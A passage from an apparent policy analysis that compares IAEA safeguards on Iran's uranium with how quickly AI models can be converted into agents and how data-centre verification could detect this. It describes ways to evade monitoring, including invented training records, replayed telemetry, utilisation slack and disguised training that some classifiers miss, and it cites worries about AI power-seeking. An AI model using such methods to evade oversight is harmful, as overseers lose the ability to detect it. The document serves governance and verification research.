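That estimate assumes every plant the state needs is ready, which is doubtful in Iran's case. The bombing damaged the known enrichment plants and the plant that converts uranium between chemical forms. So the real conversion time is probably longer, but nobody outside Iran can say by how much. The IAEA has not seen Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021 and does not know how many centrifuges Iran has.

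### From partial access to almost none

Inspections restarted on 27 August 2025 at the Bushehr power station. On 9 September the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume the other inspections. Iran promised a report on the bombed sites and the material in them "at the earliest possible time".

When the IAEA reported on 12 November, its inspectors had returned to several undamaged sites but to none of the bombed ones, and Iran had not sent the report it had promised. The agency said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material at the bombed sites, meaning the unbroken record of seals, camera images and visits that lets inspectors rely on earlier measurements. Inspectors would have to establish the whole inventory again.

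On 20 November the Board asked for regular reports on the stockpile's location, quantity and enrichment, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void. But some access continued. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that by late February inspectors had visited every undamaged site that held nuclear material at least once. At the bombed sites they still had to rely on satellite images. These showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances.

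The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped inspections for a second time. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that inspectors had since been able to visit only Bushehr, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. The agency had no current information about the other declared sites, including those it had checked during the winter.

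A settlement seemed close that month. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi indicated that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites. ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) describes these visits as a key part of the interim deal.

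The visits did not take place. In its report of 1 September, the IAEA still used the June 2025 estimate and could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Two weeks later, Grossi said inspectors had been given virtually no access to Iran's nuclear sites for six months, as Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reports.

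In its next report, on 13 November, the agency said Iran would not discuss inspections while the American president was publicly threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran said it remained committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. The agency suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

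### What everyone knew and what nobody knows

The IAEA knew on the first day that it had lost access, because it stopped the inspections itself. No sampling plan or camera could have detected the loss sooner. Governments also knew, and the latest inspections had given them a rough figure for the uranium involved. If the loss of access counts as the alarm, *D* was zero.

In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). That covers only part of the stock, and satellite pictures can't confirm it, because the trucks at the tunnel entrance could have been clearing rubble, strengthening the entrance or moving uranium.

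The new enrichment plant is a second gap. Diplomats told Reuters they believed it was inside the tunnel complex, but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. The IAEA does not know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Iran says the site was attacked in 2025. Under modified Code 3.1, the agency should have received the design when Iran decided to build the plant, but it heard about the plant one day before the war.

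Nobody has shown that Iran diverted anything, and Iran says its programme is peaceful, but nobody can rule diversion out. If Iran had moved one SQ in the last week of June 2025 and had working plants hidden somewhere, it could have finished the parts by mid-July on the IAEA's figures, about two weeks before the agency's reminder. The loss of access was an early but ambiguous alarm. It had an innocent explanation, since inspectors can't work under bombardment, and it gave governments no particular event to respond to.

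### How long the response took

Governments and the IAEA did respond, and the dates give some idea of *R*:

| Date | Step | Days since inspections stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2025 | IAEA reminds Iran of the one-month goal | 47 |
| 27 August 2025 | First inspection of any site | 75 |
| 9 September 2025 | Cairo agreement | 88 |
| 28 September 2025 | Earlier Security Council resolutions return to force | 107 |
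| 20 November 2025 | Board asks for regular reports on the stockpile | 160 |
| Mid-June 2026 | US–Iran memorandum | About 370 |
| 13 November 2026 | IAEA reports that it still has no access to the bombed sites | 518 |

Every step took longer than three weeks, the slow end of the conversion range. The Security Council measures were unusually fast because the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed any of several governments to restore them without a new vote. Britain, France and Germany began that procedure on 28 August 2025, and it still required a 30-day wait. The Council is much slower without such a shortcut. It first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after an exile group exposed the country's secret enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002.

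Military action was the exception. Israel attacked one day after the Board's finding, though it must have planned the operation long before. The bombing probably lengthened the conversion time by damaging Iran's plants. It also ended inspections, so other governments can no longer tell how much longer conversion would take or whether Iran has started it. The threat of further attacks is the only form of pressure that could work within weeks, but Iran now gives that threat as its reason for keeping inspectors out.

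## How long it takes to turn a tool AI into an agent

An AI counterpart of the IAEA's conversion table would rank models by how much work remains before they act as agents. Someone who downloads a model already trained as an agent has no conversion to do. Installing a scaffold takes minutes. Training on examples takes from about an hour to a few days, and reinforcement learning took one to eight days in several published cases. Only training a new model from scratch takes weeks on thousands of chips. The IAEA's shortest conversion time, for plutonium metal, is seven to ten days.

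Nuclear conversion ends when the metal components are made, but turning a tool AI into an agent has no clear end point because a model can be slightly better or worse at acting alone. A table of conversion times for AI therefore has to show how much a test score changed as well as how long the change took.

### A test that a tool and an agent can both take

Most of the cases use SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real software faults from 12 public Python projects. The AI system receives a fault report and the project's code, and has to write a patch that fixes the fault. The system passes if hidden tests that used to fail now succeed and nothing else breaks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

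The same model can attempt these tasks as a tool or as an agent. As a tool, it reads files that a search program picked and writes a patch in one attempt. As an agent, it explores the code, runs programs, sees what went wrong and tries again. The difference between the two scores is a fair measure of what conversion adds.

SWE-bench Verified scores are only approximate. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which stricter tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed the benchmark. The benchmark's tasks are also fairly small repairs, so a high score is weak evidence that a system could pursue a goal for weeks.

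### Models that are already agents

*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than ten downloadable models that their developers had already trained for agent work. Most had between 24 billion and 357 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Devstral-Small-2, one of the smallest at 24 billion, solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified when it could keep only a short record of its work in view, and 68 per cent when it could keep a much longer record.

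Later models are smaller still. Zhang's team started from Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in February 2026 under the heading "Towards Native Multimodal Agents". Before further training, it solved 57.2 per cent of the 397 Verified tasks in the team's final test. At two bytes per parameter, the file is about 18 gigabytes. It would download in about two and a half minutes over a gigabit connection and fit in the memory of a high-end gaming graphics card.

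A ban on agents could stop new releases of this kind, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have. Conversion time is zero for anything those copies can do, so it matters mainly for more capable models released after a ban.

### Adding a scaffold

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest early example of conversion by scaffold. The researchers added a scaffold to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without changing the model's parameters. The model solved 1.31 per cent of SWE-bench tasks as a tool and 12.47 per cent with the scaffold, though the computing cost per solved task rose from $0.13 to $1.59.

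The researchers put most of their effort into the model's commands. The model struggled with an ordinary command line, so they gave it a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, a search command that returned short results, and an editor that rejected changes containing obvious errors. On a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7 per cent as a tool, 11 per cent in a plain loop with an ordinary command line, and 18 per cent with the special commands. The plain loop accounted for more than half the gain.

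The same group later found that it could drop most of the special commands. The successor, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code for the agent, plus some more to connect it to a model and a computer. It gives the model only a command line. According to the SWE-bench team's *mini-swe-agent* page, it works with any model and can be installed with a one-line command. SWE-bench lists its July 2025 score on the Verified tasks as 65 per cent, and it has since passed 74 per cent with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

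The scaffold got much simpler while the scores rose, because the models had improved and could now do something that engineers once had to build into the scaffold. A rule against distributing scaffolds would therefore restrict something a programmer could rewrite in an afternoon.

Even a score of zero can be misleading. Dettmers (2026), one of SERA's developers, began work on coding agents in August 2024 with an eight-billion-parameter model that solved almost nothing on SWE-bench. He found that it often miscopied function names, so its commands referred to functions that didn't exist. He added a search for the nearest real name, and the score rose to 7 per cent. Ensuring that every command had its closing marker raised it to 14 per cent, and similar repairs raised it to 24 per cent, about level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at the time.

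Finding those faults took him perhaps three months. Someone with the repaired scaffold can apply it to the same model in minutes. An inspector who tested the model beforehand would have recorded a score near zero and might have classified it as a harmless tool.

### Fine-tuning on examples

SERA turns a general model into a coding agent by training it on recordings of another agent at work. A stronger "teacher" model receives a piece of working code and an instruction to fix a vaguely described problem near a randomly chosen function. The problem usually doesn't exist, but the teacher explores the code and improves something. It then describes the change in a report and tries to reproduce it from the report alone. The "student" model learns from recordings of both attempts.

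Earlier methods ran software tests to confirm that each recorded solution worked. Shen's team only compared the two patches line by line, and found that even recordings whose patches had no lines in common were just as useful at the scale they tried. The student model seems to learn how to search code and turn an intention into an edit, which it can also learn from a flawed solution.

They report costs at $2 per H100-hour, which is one hour of work by one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Dividing by two gives the computing effort for their student, Qwen3-32B, including the cost of making the examples:

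| Examples | H100-hours | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.4% |
| 400 | 38 | 33.5% |
| 1,500 | 140 | 38.9% |
| 7,400 | 691 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | 1,494 | 46.6% |

The team began with 32 chips. If those were H100s, the smallest run would take about 70 minutes and the largest about two days. The first 400 examples add nine points, while the last 8,600 add fewer than three. A version with a stronger teacher reached 49.5 per cent.

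Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, used far fewer examples. They fine-tuned GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, on recordings of 78 long sessions in which doctoral students worked with GPT-5 on programming and research tasks. The model's average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten multi-part tasks, rose from 45.1 to 73.5 per cent. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air went from 17.0 to 34.3 per cent.

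By a rough calculation, this training takes little computing. The sessions averaged 42,400 tokens (word fragments), or 3.3 million in all. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb, so one pass through the data would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about five hours. Memory is the larger obstacle, because the model's parameters alone fill about 710 gigabytes and eight H100s hold 640. A cluster big enough to train the model could finish a pass in minutes.

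LIMI is weaker evidence than the size of the gain suggests. The training sessions and the test covered the same two kinds of work and ran in the same software environment. The query that illustrates the method, building a web version of the board game Gomoku, is also one of the ten AgencyBench tasks. On other benchmarks, where the model had no access to that environment, its average score rose by only 1.3 points.

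The choice of examples also mattered a lot. For comparison, the team fine-tuned GLM-4.5 on three other collections. One, with ten thousand coding examples, raised its score by less than three points, and the other two lowered it. Fine-tuning can convert a model very quickly, but only after someone has found examples that work.

### Reinforcement learning

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a well-documented case of conversion by reinforcement learning. The developers gave Qwen3-32B about 4,500 software tasks and rewarded it only when its patch passed the tests. They used 64 H100s for six days:

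64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 H100-hours

The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42 per cent with a single attempt at each task. It reached 59 per cent when the system made 16 attempts and used other programs to choose the best one. The higher figure partly reflects the extra computing used to run the system, so 42 per cent is the fairer measure of the conversion.

The six-day figure excludes a lot of preparation. Each training step ran 512 test environments at once, and parallel experiments created thousands, which crashed the software managing them. The developers had to build a system that spread the work over more than 1,000 processor cores. They also tried other collections of tasks, with limited success. When they fine-tuned the model on recordings from Anthropic's Claude before applying reinforcement learning, it had not improved after 100 rounds.

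Another reinforcement-learning project, SkyRL-Agent, used 4,601 H100-hours to raise the same base model's score to 39.4 per cent. Shen and colleagues estimate from their fitted cost curve that SERA's method would reach that score for $352, or about 176 H100-hours. Savings that large could make a table of AI conversion times badly out of date within a year.

Results from late 2026 vary widely. Training runs for a 14-billion-parameter model in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) took six to eight days on 64 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B in 21 to 50 hours (168 to 401 chip-hours) on one server with eight AMD MI355X chips. By peak speed, an MI355X equals about two and a half H100s, so this would be very roughly 400 to 1,000 H100-hours. With their best-checked tasks, the model's score rose from 57.2 to 62.6 per cent.

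*SPROUT* (2026) reports a larger gain from training the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B. The model's score on the hard part of SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult variant of SWE-bench, rose from 62.7 to 84.3 per cent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, its score rose from 49.4 to 64.0 per cent. Each training step took 2.28 hours, so 80 steps, the number in Zhang's runs, would take a little over a week.

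In the same comparison, the standard method scored 39.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench, 24.7 points behind SPROUT and ten points below the model's score before training. Several days of reinforcement learning can evidently make a model a worse agent on some tasks.

### The conversion table

As long as capable models are free to download, no one needs to train one from scratch. The last row of the table shows how much computation a download saves. Alibaba says it trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the rule of thumb gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or five million H100-hours. That would take three weeks on 10,000 H100s, or about nine years on the 64 used to train DeepSWE.

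| Starting point | Case | Hardware and elapsed time | H100-hours | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable agent | Qwen3.5-9B | One gaming card; minutes to download | 0 | None needed (57.2% on 397 Verified tasks) |
| Question-answering model plus scaffold | GPT-4 Turbo with SWE-agent | No training hardware; minutes to install | 0 | 1.3% to 12.5% on SWE-bench |
| Fine-tuning, 78 examples | GLM-4.5 (LIMI) | Large cluster; minutes per pass (estimate) | About 5 per pass (estimate) | 45.1% to 73.5% on AgencyBench |
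| Fine-tuning, 400 examples | Qwen3-32B (SERA) | 32 H100s; about 70 minutes | 38 | 24.4% to 33.5% on Verified |
| Fine-tuning, 16,000 examples | Qwen3-32B (SERA) | 32 H100s; about 2 days | 1,494 | 24.4% to 46.6% on Verified |
| Reinforcement learning, 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B | 8 MI355Xs; 21–50 hours | 400–1,000 (estimate) | 57.2% to 62.6% on 397 Verified tasks |
| Reinforcement learning, 2025 | Qwen3-32B (DeepSWE) | 64 H100s; 6 days | 9,216 | 23% to 42% on Verified |
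| Training from nothing | A model like Qwen3-32B | 10,000 H100s; about 3 weeks | 5 million (estimate) | No earlier model to compare |

The scaffold times don't include writing the software, and the reinforcement learning times don't include failed experiments. The SERA rows include the time spent making the examples, but the LIMI row doesn't.

### The head start in the base models

Most of these models were partly agents before anyone converted them. DeepSWE's base model, Qwen3-32B, already solved 23 per cent of the tasks. Together AI describes DeepSWE as trained "entirely from scratch", meaning only that it used reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first. Shen's team also chose Qwen3-32B, because it was better than its predecessor at calling outside programs. LIMI started from GLM-4.5, which its developers had already trained for agent work. Qwen3.5-9B started with a higher score than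 DeepSWE ever reached in a single attempt.

So the table mostly records how long it took to improve a weak or moderately good agent. GPT-4 Turbo and Dettmers's eight-billion-parameter model are the closest examples of a tool becoming an agent, and in both cases the engineers did not change the model itself. But both models had already learned from vast amounts of text and computer code, some of which presumably described how people solve problems step by step.

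A government could ask developers to leave agent training out of the models they publish. That would probably lengthen some of these times, especially for reinforcement learning. As Shen and colleagues explain, a model that starts out too weak mostly fails, so it has few successes to learn from. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 9.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after reinforcement learning, but 31.7 per cent after training on SERA's examples. Somebody converting a real tool would therefore probably start with examples and use reinforcement learning later, if at all.

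### If everything is ready beforehand

The AI equivalent of the IAEA's fully prepared state is someone who has written and tested the scaffold, collected the examples, built the test environments and obtained the chips, and lacks only the model.

Conversion with a scaffold already takes only minutes. Fine-tuning takes much less time if the examples are made in advance, because making them accounts for about 70 per cent of SERA's computing. All of them can be made beforehand, since a student model can learn from recordings that are much older than it is. The training itself takes 0.028 H100-hours per example, or 11 H100-hours for 400 examples and 448 for 16,000.

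Elapsed time then depends on the number of chips, much as enrichment time depends on the size of the plant. If the work divides evenly, the time is the number of H100-hours divided by the number of H100s:

| Conversion, with everything prepared | H100-hours left | On 8 H100s | On 64 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 0 | Minutes | Minutes |
| Fine-tuning on 400 examples | 11 | 1.4 hours | 11 minutes |
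| Fine-tuning on 16,000 examples | 448 | 2.3 days | 7 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, as for DeepSWE | 9,216 | 48 days | 6 days |
| Training from nothing | 5 million | About 70 years | About 9 years |

These figures are lower limits, because real training doesn't divide perfectly across chips and some of these jobs might not fit on eight chips without changes. They still show that a single conversion time per row would hide as much variation as the IAEA's single range for low-enriched uranium does.

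Reinforcement learning is hard to do in advance because the model has to make its own attempts, so training can't begin until the owner has the model. A team could partly get around this by training an existing model with reinforcement learning first, recording its successes and using them as examples for the new model. But Shen and colleagues note that a student model rarely does much better than its teacher. Fast conversion would therefore produce agents about as good as those already available, while a clearly better agent might need days or weeks of reinforcement learning.

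That limit applies to learning from examples, and it may not stop someone from using a scaffold to turn a model into an agent. A question-answering model much more capable than today's agents might need only a simple loop to outperform them. The history of SWE-agent and its successor suggests this, although developers trained many of the later models to act as well as to answer.

Few countries come close to being as prepared as the IAEA assumes, but much of the preparation for turning a tool AI into an agent is already online. Shen's team has published more than 200,000 recordings with its training code. The DeepSWE developers released their data, code and training records. Zhang's team found that 55 per cent of the tasks it judged had tests that rejected correct solutions, and released 1,087 checked tasks that others can use without repeating that work. In the team's experiments, models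 trained on the checked tasks gained an average of 3.9 percentage points across two benchmarks, compared with 1.4 for models trained on unchecked tasks.

Incompatibility between a model and its scaffold can still cause delays. SERA's models learned one set of commands, and they perform much worse in a scaffold that uses different commands or even slightly different formatting. For instance, they may repeatedly check an edit that was already correct. Shen's team also published a small program that translates between formats.

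A model also has to be converted only once. A state has to process more uranium for each additional bomb, but a person who converts a model can share the result, and everyone who receives it starts from the first row of the table.

### AI designed to stay a tool

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding these problems with a "Scientist AI", a model designed to explain the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to account for the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. The researchers intend the system for research and as a guardrail that checks the actions of AI agents.

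They worry mainly about unintended agency. A model that learns by earning rewards might start to pursue goals of its own, and one that imitates human writing might pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They would therefore train Scientist AI towards a fixed objective that doesn't depend on how its answers affect the world. It could also answer questions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. When forecasting an election, for example, the model would then have no opportunity to choose a forecast that makes itself come true.

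*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the idea with two components, a Predictor that estimates probabilities and a Scaffold that decides what to do with the estimates. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) explains that the design prevents the effects of deployed predictions from feeding back into the Predictor's training. The Predictor therefore has no incentive to choose an answer for its effects.

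*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a passive Predictor that could still be part of a system that acts. In response to the worry that a passive system couldn't compete, the paper places agency in "explicit, audited Scaffold code" or with humans. The Scaffold could run searches and look things up while the Predictor stayed passive. The paper leaves the design of a full agent out of scope, so it provides no conversion time to add to the table.

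It is easy to see how a conversion might work in principle. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a Predictor that estimates whether a software patch will repair a weakness, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. A guardrail would use those estimates to block bad patches. A different program could ask an ordinary language model for 20 possible patches, get the Predictor's estimate for each, apply the most promising one and repeat. At each step it would choose the action *a* with the highest value of:

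*P*(goal reached | present situation, *a*)

This is a simple form of planning. Fifty steps with 20 options each would require 1,000 estimates, which might be slow and expensive, but the Predictor would not need retraining. A guardrail has to forecast the consequences of actions, and an agent needs the same forecasts to choose what to do. A more accurate Predictor would therefore be better for both purposes.

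Someone with a copy of the Predictor could also retrain it. The safeguards describe how its developers would train it, but a later owner could use rewards or recordings of agents instead. It is unclear how long that would take. A model that works with probabilities and carefully labelled evidence might adapt more slowly than a chatbot, or the main obstacles might be in the formatting, as Dettmers found.

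Published criticism has focused on the guardrail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) uses results from cryptography and complexity theory to argue that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful AI system. It also asks why anyone would use the untrusted system if the filter is just as capable. One reason is that the untrusted system can carry out tasks, but that advantage would also give the owner of a Scientist AI a reason to convert it into an agent.

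A more sympathetic assessment, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), calls the proposal an architectural bet that developers may avoid deception and power-seeking if they put growing capability into explanation and prediction. That could be a large benefit even if conversion is easy. The Predictor would not turn itself into an agent, and if a person converted it, the goal would be written in code that others could read. But Bengio and colleagues warn that some people may deliberately deploy dangerous systems, and a design that prevents accidental agency does little to stop them.

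The dispute is still largely theoretical, and the measured conversions come from ordinary language models. To test it directly, a team of engineers could add a scaffold to a working Predictor, then retrain the model, and record its SWE-bench score at the end of each day. Without such a result, a cautious planner would put Scientist AI in the same row as other question-answering models, with a conversion time of minutes once somebody has written the scaffold.

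## What verification in declared data centres could detect, and how fast

A verifier has the best chance of noticing a tool-to-agent conversion in a declared data centre, because an operator that cheats there has to do so on monitored equipment.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues listed ten ways to check compliance, ranging from satellite images and customs records to inspections and chips that report their own use. They wanted warnings to be "early", before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", so that a violation would very probably be detected. This is close to the IAEA's idea of timely detection, but it sets no time limit. To set one comparable to the IAEA's one month for plutonium, planners of AI inspections would first have to decide how quickly a violation would give the violator a meaningful advantage.

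Most proposals are designed to detect very large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its scheme to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. Even 1,000 chips running for two months would use 1.44 million chip-hours. The six-day reinforcement-learning run that produced DeepSWE used 9,216 chip-hours, less than one per cent of that.

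The main methods differ in what they reveal and how soon:

| Method | What the verifier observes | Timing of checks | Delay before an alarm | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Number and type of chips | Periodic | Until the next count | Could start almost at once, given access |
| Cameras | Movement of people and equipment | Continuous recording | Until someone reviews the pictures | Already standard in data centres |
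| Design checks | Rooms, cables and power supplies | Mostly during construction | Can precede any violation | Established in nuclear safeguards |
| Sampled training records | Traces saved by the chips | Periodic | Until inspectors take and analyse a sample | Needs more secure chips |
| Re-running declared work | Whether results can be reproduced | Periodic | Until the repeat run finishes | Needs trusted computers and more research |
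| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Continuous logging | Until someone analyses the log | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Limits on links | Whether chips can exchange data quickly | Continuous | Meant to prevent large runs | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power meter for the site | Rhythm of large-scale training | Continuous | Minutes to a day | Tested in simulation |
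| Probe on each chip | Rapid changes in electric current | Continuous | Seconds, plus analysis | Tested on one chip |
| Resident inspectors | Equipment, staff and any records they may read | Continuous presence | Depends on their access | Established in nuclear safeguards |

### Chips, cameras and buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that international inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would rather track chips than hunt for secret buildings, because developers may learn to spread a training run over many sites and the supply chain for advanced chips is narrow. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) of their report adds that inspections could begin almost immediately if governments agreed to them.

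Krawec (2026) is less hopeful about inventories in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, which compares 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI counterparts. The counterpart of a nuclear plant's stock list would be a confidential report of every chip, processor, memory unit and network device in a data centre. She considers this hard to achieve because it needs a central authority with the power to demand it. The option she rates most feasible is a public database of news, company announcements and shipping data, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. Her disagreement with MIRI is smaller than it looks, because MIRI assumes that governments have already made an agreement, while she asks what could happen before they do.

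Even a perfect chip inventory would not detect a conversion, because the chips stay in the building. If the operator spent all of March training agents, the chip counts on 1 March and 31 March would still match.

Cameras can show someone tampering with a meter or carrying out a server, but they also can't show which program a server is running. Baker and colleagues treat cameras as a supplement to other methods and suggest that inspectors examine the recordings on site, as the IAEA often does. An incident might therefore go unnoticed until the next visit.

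Inspectors could also check a data centre's design during construction for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips, and later look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. Like the IAEA's rule on early notice of new plants, these checks could give warning long before any violation. But they only help against an operator who needs extra space, and DeepSWE's 64 chips would fit among the thousands that a large site has already declared.

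### Records of training

The idea of checking the training itself comes largely from Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's scheme, chips occasionally save a trace of the model they are working on, and the developer keeps a record of each training run. Inspectors later check that the records account for a sample of the traces. They don't have to examine every trace, just as they don't have to examine every container of plutonium, because a modest sample is likely to reveal a large violation.

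Small violations would take far more checks to find than large ones. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, and each check examines one chip at one random moment in a 30-day month. If an undeclared job takes up half of the site's capacity, four checks have a 94 per cent chance of finding it. A run like DeepSWE's would take up only 0.13 per cent of the month's chip time, so inspectors would need about 1,800 checks for a 90 per cent chance. For fine-tuning on 400 ready-made examples, which takes about 11 chip-hours, they would need about 1.5 million checks for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the job whenever they come across it.

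Inspectors can test a declared training run by repeating part of it. They take two neighbouring snapshots of the model, redo the training between them on computers they trust, and check whether the result matches the second snapshot. For a model in use, they can regenerate a random sample of its answers. The results may differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because the output of some programs depends on the exact hardware and on small random effects.

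An operator could also invent a plausible record for training that never took place. One defence is to require a random order for the training data, which the verifier can check. Baker and colleagues point out that this defence cannot be used when the model generates its own data during training. DeepSWE learned this way, from its own attempts at software tasks. Other checks might work instead, but reinforcement learning would be harder to verify than ordinary fine-tuning even if the operator declared it.

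Repeating declared work can't reveal work that the operator has left out. For that, Baker and colleagues propose a kind of bookkeeping in which the verifier calculates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken:

*chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)*

The number of chip-hours that declared work should take depends on utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Meters record how many hours the chips were active, and any large surplus over the expected number needs an explanation. The calculation resembles the IAEA's material balance, with chip-hours in place of kilograms.

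But utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and how well engineers have programmed it. Training a model like Qwen3-32B would need about 4.86 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator achieves 42, the operator finishes with about 230,000 H100-hours to spare, enough for 25 runs like DeepSWE's.

While training Llama 3, Meta's engineers saw the speed of their chips vary by 1 to 2 per cent over the day as the temperature changed. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, that variation is about eight to sixteen times the share of a month's chip time that DeepSWE's training would use. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip suit rules that can tolerate a small undeclared share. A rule against conversion could not tolerate one, because a conversion needs only a small share.

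### Traffic between chips

In a large training run, many chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. Network taps could record a random sample of this traffic, and analysts could check whether it fits the declared work. Tapping every link would mean redesigning equipment that manufacturers often package together with the chip. Analysts also couldn't check the traffic if the operator encrypted it and kept the key.

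Scher and Thiergart prefer to restrict the links between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection can carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train across several groups. Inspectors could enforce this limit without reading any code, and the hardware would need only minor changes.

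This might work well against a run that needs 10,000 chips. But DeepSWE's 64 chips would fit inside half of one group, and SERA's 32 inside a quarter. The groups would have to be much smaller to stop such projects, and a group too small to train a modest model might also be too small to run a large one for ordinary users.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Scher and Thiergart expected it to be difficult to identify a computer's work from outside measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state was trying to hide it. Several tests in 2026 have been more encouraging, at least for distinguishing training from inference (using a finished model to produce answers).

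Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips already produce, such as power and memory use, to detect hidden training. They tested 152 workloads, including 59 disguised training jobs. Accuracy averaged 98.2 per cent but fell to 42.6 per cent on the hardest disguise, according to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. A more basic weakness is that the operator controls the software that reports the readings and could replay old ones.

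Gargiulo and Kulp got around this by clamping their own probe to the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier trained on these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. It can recognise training mainly because the chip behaves differently when it updates the model's parameters, which never happens during inference.

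This is the most promising result for catching small conversions, because the recordings included fine-tuning on a single chip. The researchers also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught three of the four disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the remaining one only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until the researchers added a rule that raised the figure to at least 98 per cent.

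Monitoring a whole data centre of 10,000 chips this way would take 10,000 probes, unless inspectors moved a smaller number around and accepted gaps. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously. A day contains 17,280 five-second periods, so at 97 per cent accuracy the classifier would mislabel about 518 of them on every chip. Not all of those errors would be false alarms, and the verifier could reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious readings in a row, but it would then detect a real violation later.

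The verifier also has to compare the measurements with what the operator declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) concerns this step, and cites a set of H200 recordings that include episodes of training hidden in declared inference.

A single meter on the building's power supply would be much cheaper. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. During large-scale training, chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Temperature changes and slow components make the rhythm drift, so the researchers tracked it with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research for detecting a faint tone whose pitch slowly changes. The meter has to take at least two readings a second.

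When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the method detected at least 96 per cent of them from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in each five-minute period. At that rate, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining the results over longer periods cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.1 per cent for a whole day.

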